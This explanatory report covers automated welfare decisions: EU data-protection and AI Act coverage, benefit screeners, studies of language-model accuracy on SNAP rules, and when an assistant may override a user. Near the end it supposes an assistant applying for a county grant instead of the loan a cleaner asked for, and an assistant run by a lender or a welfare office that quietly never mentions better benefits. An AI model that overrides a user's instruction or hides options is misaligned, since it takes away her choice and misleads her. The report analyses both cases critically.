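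People had to request even this money. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) told group members that they could not claim compensation unless they registered by 6 March 2026, and late registration closed in May. Registration helps the administrator divide a fixed sum and identify people who want an individual assessment of the harm they suffered. But the government already knew enough about the group members to write to them. Those who did not reply will get nothing, even though the government had earlier raised debts against people who left its letters unanswered.

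### What European law covers

The European Union has two laws that bear on automated benefit decisions. Both work best for people who know that a decision has been made about them.

#### Data protection

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal effects on them or affect them to a similar degree. A government can still automate such decisions under a law that contains suitable safeguards.

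SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and left the decisions to banks. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. A benefits agency would therefore find it hard to avoid Article 22 by having an official sign whatever the model recommends.

In February 2025 the Court ruled on a case in which a phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. It held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of which personal data had been used and how, and that a complicated formula was not enough. If Kenya had the same rule, the authority's ten-page reply would probably not have satisfied it.

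Neither ruling concerned a person whom an authority had left alone. If a European city copied the Los Angeles programme and its staff phoned only people with high scores, then by the reasoning in the SCHUFA case, the score would already have decided who got no call. Missing a chance to get several thousand euros to stay in one's home could well count as a significant effect. The argument is weaker for a letter about a benefit that people can claim anyway, because someone who gets no letter still has the same legal rights.

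The GDPR also lets anybody ask an authority what data it holds about them and whether it uses automated decisions of this kind. This right does cover people whom a model passed over, but they have to suspect there is something to ask about.

The EU may change the GDPR. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed a negotiating position on data protection reform. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* explains that negotiations come next, so the existing law still applied in December 2026.

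#### The AI Act

The EU AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if public authorities are meant to use it to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. High-risk systems must meet standards for data, record-keeping and human oversight, and authorities must tell people when such a system is being used on them.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits agency that launches a model in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply.

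The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that harms them, even if a human made the final choice. Here it goes further than Article 22. But the postponement covers the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so it is doubtful that anyone can rely on this right before December 2027.

The examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance suggest that whether any of this applies to a decision not to contact someone depends on how the authority uses the system's results. A system that invites people to a mammogram and checks whether they are eligible is high-risk, even though nobody applied. A system that only identifies people in need of preventive care is not high-risk, as long as the authority doesn't use the results to prioritise people, exclude them or otherwise influence their access.

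The Los Angeles programme has about 750 places a year, and its list determines who can be offered one. A similar European system would be used to prioritise people, so it would probably be high-risk. A system that sent letters about a benefit open to everyone who qualifies might not be high-risk, unless it also checked their eligibility. The boundary may change, because the Commission's detailed guidelines on these categories were still a draft in mid-2026, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*.

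The EU AI Act's *Recital 58* raises another doubt. It describes people "applying for or receiving" public assistance as dependent on it and vulnerable, but someone who has never been contacted is doing neither. This shouldn't exclude them, because the recital only gives the reasons for the rule, and the rule itself refers to people in general. Still, the wording suggests that the drafters were mainly thinking of applicants and recipients.

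| Rule | Does it apply in December 2026? | Does it cover someone whom nobody contacted? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR limits on fully automated decisions | Yes | Perhaps, if staff follow the score and a lot is at stake |
| GDPR right to ask about one's data | Yes | Yes, but the person has to ask |
| AI Act duties for high-risk systems | No | Probably, if the list rations a limited service |
| AI Act right to an explanation | Doubtful | Only if leaving someone out counts as a decision |

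Simple software that follows fixed rules, like that used for many automatic child benefits, may not count as AI. This is one reason AUTO-WELF's *Getting people involved in welfare automation*, which draws on research in eight European countries, proposes a public register of the algorithms governments use in welfare, including simple ones the AI Act doesn't cover.

### Remedies and their limits

People need **notice** before they can use any other remedy. When a system pays some families automatically, the agency could write to the other parents on the register, explain that it hasn't been able to confirm their entitlement, and enclose a form. This wouldn't reach families who aren't on the register, and it doesn't suit a risk list. A letter telling 890 people that the county expects them to keep their homes would puzzle most of them, and the 43 about to lose theirs might take it as a reason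 not to ask for help. Publicising the programme and accepting referrals would be better, although it would bring in far more people than there are places for.

Reasons are useful if people can act on them. "Your radio raised your premium by 34 shillings a month" is better than a list of 43 variables, because the family then knows what to check and can judge whether an appeal is worth the trouble. If agencies worry that people who know the weights will cheat, the Jamaican tests suggest that a formula can work without counting the possessions that are easiest to hide.

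Human review helps only if the reviewer can depart from the score, which a repeat interview like those in the Philippines doesn't allow. A reviewer in Murang'a would need the authority to consider the failed harvest and charge the couple according to what they earned. That takes time and judgement, which the formula was supposed to save, and it again allows the favouritism and inconsistency that formulas are meant to prevent.

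These remedies all depend on a complaint, so they do little about exclusion that nobody has noticed. AUTO-WELF also proposes that each EU country have an "Algorithm Ombudsman" to protect people's rights and document their experiences. Such a body would be most useful if it could order random audits on its own initiative. Kenya's Ombudsman got a reply from the health authority only because journalists had complained, and the reply left out the weights.

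People should keep the right to apply when benefits are automated, because it lets those who have been missed force a decision. For this to work, the office has to judge an application on the facts and not send it back through the model that missed the person. It should also backdate the money. If a register omits a child born in January and the parents apply in September, they should not lose eight months of benefit because the state failed to act first as it had promised.

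Korea's plan to treat government records as an application for its basic and disability pensions could help here. If the law gives that application a date and requires the office to send the person its decision, including a refusal, people get the legal advantages of a claim without having to make one. People missing from the data would still need an application form.

A right to apply protects a tenant less when the help is discretionary. The tenant can insist that somebody consider the case and correct any wrong facts, but the county can still give the last available place to someone else.

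## Can an AI assistant help people claim without deciding for them?

A right to apply is worth more when applying takes little effort. Software that works for the claimant can find benefits, fill in the forms and file them when the claimant tells it to. The person still makes a request, so the office has to make a decision and the date is on file. Claimants can do this without mastering the rules, and the state doesn't have to search everyone's records.

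### Finding a benefit and getting it

MyFriendBen is a free online screener that launched in Colorado in 2023 and has since spread to North Carolina and four other states. People answer questions about their household, income and expenses. After about six minutes they get a list of benefits and tax credits, with the cash value of each and the time it takes to apply.

*The MyFriendBen Benefits Screener* (Coffey and Chambers, 2026), a study for the Urban Institute think tank, examined who used the tool in Colorado and North Carolina and whether it helped them. PeerTA's *How Digital Eligibility Screening Tools Can Improve Access to Public Benefits* (2026), a US government brief on the evaluation, reports that many users discovered new programmes, and most of those who applied for something new got at least one benefit or service. Many people still needed help to understand the requirements and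 finish an application.

The approval result is encouraging, but it covers only people who applied, and they may have had the clearest claims or the most energy. It doesn't show how many users saw the list but didn't apply. Some of the successful applicants might have applied without the screener, so the result can't show how much the screener helped.

The operators' own estimates suggest that many people stop after seeing the list. In 2023 the tool screened almost 5,500 Colorado households and found about $30 million in benefits for them, of which they obtained an estimated $5 million, according to The Colorado Sun (2024). Gary Community Ventures' *MyFriendBen receives $2.4M grant to expand access to public benefits* later reported that more than $800 million in benefits had been found across the state and about $12 million, or 1.5 percent, had been delivered. The operators may not hear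 about every successful claim, and some users may only have been curious. Even so, a gap this large suggests that knowing about a benefit often isn't enough to get it.

Maryland saw a similar result when the non-profit mRelief messaged families about SNAP. According to mRelief's *Maryland SUN Bucks Impact Report*, 28,401 households, or 17 percent, began the screener and 55 percent of those finished it. More than 2,700 households then enrolled, which is under 2 percent of the roughly 167,000 households these figures imply. Some of those that enrolled would probably have done so anyway.

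### How often language models get the rules wrong

A language model could do more than a list to help people claim. In December 2025, Nava, a company that builds software for public services, was piloting an assistant that fills in benefit applications from existing data. But the best evidence so far is about answering questions rather than filing claims.

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits, who help clients apply but don't decide their claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP. One group worked alone and got 49 percent right. The others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers wrote the suggestions in advance and varied the share that was correct from 53 to 100 percent. The best versions raised caseworkers' scores by 27 percentage points, and the worst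 by 8.

The researchers also compared answers to the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion:

| Caseworkers' accuracy | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium questions | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard questions | 22% | 68% | 13% |

Only four of these questions were easy, so the first row is the least certain. But caseworkers clearly had trouble telling good advice from bad. Their opinion of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its actual accuracy (0.04), although they had four years' experience on average. A claimant reading the same advice alone would probably catch fewer mistakes.

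Nava's real chatbot correctly answered 85 percent of multiple-choice questions and 76 percent of a smaller set of open-ended ones. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, also describes a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers. About 65 percent of those with access used the chatbot, but use declined over time, and the evidence on whether it reduced administrative burden was inconclusive.

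General-purpose models have improved quickly, but their answers still leave things out. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests them on 230 SNAP questions, with another model playing the claimant. Experts set roughly seven criteria for a reliable answer to each question. On 12 October 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, met 77 percent of the criteria, so a typical answer missed one or two. The best model in the original June study met 68 percent. An AI judge marked the answers and agreed with experts on 81 percent of a sample. Where they disagreed, the judge was more often too strict, so the true scores may be a little higher.

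In June, models that had to answer without asking follow-up questions or searching the web met an average of 28 percent of the criteria. The average rose to 53 percent when they could ask questions and to 58 percent when they could also search.

Some gaps have little to do with the model. One test question was how long unspent SNAP money stays on a card in Missouri after a person stops qualifying. The state keeps its policy memos behind a password, so the model could not confirm which of two federal options applied. It advised the user to plan for the stricter one and check with the office, which seems about right.

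Other mistakes could put claimants in debt. The models in the June study averaged 56 percent on questions about reporting a change, such as a cut in working hours. If an assistant wrongly tells a claimant not to report extra earnings, she may have to repay the benefit herself, since the claim is in her name.

A small service backed by staff can limit the damage. Guarino's *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits* describes a chatbot for people whose monthly payment had not arrived. The service was small enough for staff to handle difficult cases by hand. When one user switched to Haitian Creole, the chatbot continued in Creole.

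### A need the user has not mentioned

So far the user has asked about benefits, but an assistant may also infer a need from something else the user says. Code for America's *Designing Chatbots That Improve the Experience of Accessing Benefits* recommends that benefits chatbots offer some help proactively, for example when programmes have linked eligibility. Someone who asks about food assistance may well qualify for Medicaid too.

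London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, offer a way to think about such cases, using Sen and Nussbaum's idea of capabilities. Their model has these parts:

- Q, a person's freedom, is the set of lives she could lead, given her resources, her abilities and the society around her. Information counts as a resource.
- Q*, her real freedom, is the part of Q in which she reaches a minimum level of every basic capability, such as bodily health.
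- v, her considered values, rates each life separately on each of her goals, so a gain on one goal doesn't automatically make up for a loss on another.
- M(Q, v) is the set of her best available lives. A life belongs to it if no other life in Q is at least as good on every goal and better on one.

An interaction that changes her freedom from Q to Q′ is permissible only if it meets two conditions. The first is that Q* must not become empty, so she must still be able to live above all the minimums. The second is:

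for every b in M(Q, v), there is some b′ in Q′ with v(b′) ⪰ v(b)

The symbol ⪰ means "at least as good on every goal". Whichever of her best options she would have picked, an option at least as good by her own values must remain.

Assistance must improve a person's access to basic capabilities or her ability to pursue the life she values; avoiding harm is not enough. A speaker that plays music on command may be handy, but London and Heidari would call it a weak benefit for most people.

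The model allows some paternalism. London and Heidari borrow a case from the philosopher Alan Goldman, in which a man absorbed in conversation steps onto a downtown train when he wants to go uptown, and his friend pulls him off. The friend overrides what the man is doing to serve what he wants. London and Heidari consider this justified only if it passes each of four tests.

### A loan or a grant

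Suppose a cleaner asks an assistant to get her a $1,500 loan to repair the car she drives to work. The loan would arrive tomorrow and cost her $240 in interest. From what she has said about her income, she also appears to qualify for a $1,500 county grant, but it would take six weeks to arrive.

If she cares about cost and speed, neither option is better on both, because the grant is cheaper but slower than the loan. Suppose the assistant applies for the grant instead of the loan, and she has no other way to borrow by tomorrow. None of her remaining options is as fast as the loan, so the assistant has broken the second condition, even if most people in her position would prefer the grant.

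The four tests give the same result:

| Overriding her is justified only if | In this case |
|---|---|
| The helper knows what she would choose if she were well informed | Doubtful, since she may care more about speed than interest |
| She lacks a fact that would change her choice | Possibly, if she hasn't heard of the grant |
| There is no way to tell her in time | No, because she is in the middle of a conversation with the assistant |
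| Overriding her imposes no burden greater than the risk of her missing the better option | Doubtful, because she could lose her job during six weeks without a car |

The third test settles most cases of this kind, because an assistant that can override a request can nearly always send a message first. It should tell her about the grant, explain why she might qualify and how long it takes, and then arrange the loan if she still wants it. Raising the grant again every time she logs in would be closer to pressuring her than informing her.

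Mentioning the grant counts as assistance under London and Heidari's verbal explanation of their formula, but not under the formula itself. The formula requires a new option that is better than one of her old best options on some goal and worse on none, and the grant is slower than the loan. The verbal explanation includes any new way of pursuing her plans that takes nothing away. It seems better than the formula here, because people can be glad of a choice that involves a trade-off. The assistant might also find that she can borrow now, claim the grant and use it to repay the loan early. If the county allows this, she gets the speed of the loan at a lower cost, which would satisfy the formula too.

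Given the error rates, the assistant should say that she *may* qualify and should not hold up the loan while it checks. It should also be careful about how much of its reasoning it shows. If it has guessed from her messages that she is pregnant or has left a violent partner, stating this on a shared phone could do harm, so it could ask instead whether she would like to check for other help.

People can settle some of this in advance. London and Heidari give the example of someone who installs software before a night out to stop himself sending messages when drunk. A claimant could similarly tell an assistant to file for anything worth more than $50 a month that doesn't involve a home visit. The assistant would then act on her instructions, even if she hadn't yet asked about a particular benefit. MyFriendBen has a milder version of this arrangement. Denver Human Services' *Do I Qualify for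 Government Benefits?* explains that users can leave contact details if they want to hear about new benefits they qualify for, and can otherwise stay anonymous.

### What OpenAI wants its models to do

Most people who ask an AI for a loan will be using a general assistant, so its developer's policy matters. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, uses five values to reorganise the company's public description of how its models should behave. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent. Models should serve what people value, and people's instructions are usually the clearest signal of that. Where instructions don't cover a situation, models should use judgement while staying faithful to what people intend.

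Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new part of the Model Spec explains how a model should use conversations and stored memories to understand what people want. One of the five values, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

In the cleaner's case, this policy and London and Heidari's model appear to agree. Her instruction is strong evidence that she wants the loan but weaker evidence that she would turn down a grant she has never heard of. Telling her about the grant therefore serves both her intentions and her agency, while applying for it instead would not.

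They start from different premises, though. London and Heidari judge help by a person's considered values, and call it a breakdown in agency when someone makes an important choice on a passing desire that conflicts with those values. An assistant using this standard could decide that it understands a person's values better than she does. London and Heidari guard against this by warning that helpers often misjudge other people's values, while OpenAI gives instructions more weight. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is its own goal and not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. If models obeyed only the instructions that OpenAI thought good for society, the company would be deciding what is moral for a great many people.

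In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version of the spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases. The cleaner's case is fairly easy. A harder one would be a user with a gambling problem who asks for the same loan and says the car is none of the assistant's business.

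### People who never open the app

An assistant may do nothing for people who don't know that help exists, have no suitable phone or distrust anything that asks about income. MyFriendBen tries to win trust by keeping users anonymous and not asking about immigration status, but people have to visit the site to find that out. Vals AI also notes that many of the models that do best on its test are not free, so the people who most need good advice may have to rely on worse models.

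Proactive outreach is still useful here because a letter or call can reach people who would never look for a screener. An assistant could then help them with the form.

### If applying costs almost nothing

Making it easier to apply could also overload agencies. Suppose an office receives and decides 1,000 claims a month, and assistants raise the number it receives to 1,500. After six months it has a backlog of 3,000, and a new applicant waits three months. Good assistants could offset some of this by sending complete applications and warning people whose claims are hopeless. Where an office refuses many applications for procedural reasons, complete forms might save a lot of repeat work. The work saved may still be less than the work the extra claims create.

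The effect on self-targeting depends on how the office establishes need. If it checks actual income, an extra applicant who doesn't qualify wastes time but should get nothing. If it uses a proxy means test, each better-off household that applies might be approved by mistake. Many middle-income Indonesian households didn't apply because they expected to be rejected, but they would have little reason not to try if an assistant on their phone could file the claim in a minute. An assistant with access to the formula's weights could also coach a family on which possessions to leave out.

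Rather than make forms tedious again, an office could verify more of what applicants tell it, or hire more staff.

### Whose assistant is it?

An assistant that works for the claimant usually belongs to someone else. If a lender runs the cleaner's assistant and earns $240 when she borrows, the lender has a reason not to tell her about the grant. London and Heidari would call it deception if the lender deliberately kept her from learning of a better option, and exploitation if it steered her for its own gain. She would probably never find out, because she would receive the loan she asked for.

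OpenAI's policy may not fully protect her. It lets developers direct their applications within OpenAI's limits, and users direct the work within the developers' limits. A lender might therefore build an assistant that discusses only loans. The policy also requires honesty, so the assistant shouldn't tell her that no grants exist, but a failure to mention them is harder to police.

Public agencies can have conflicts of interest too. A welfare office that is short of money could offer an assistant that answers every question accurately but never mentions a benefit the user hasn't named. An auditor could test for this by giving the details of the same invented household to the office's assistant and to an independent screener, then comparing the benefits each one lists.
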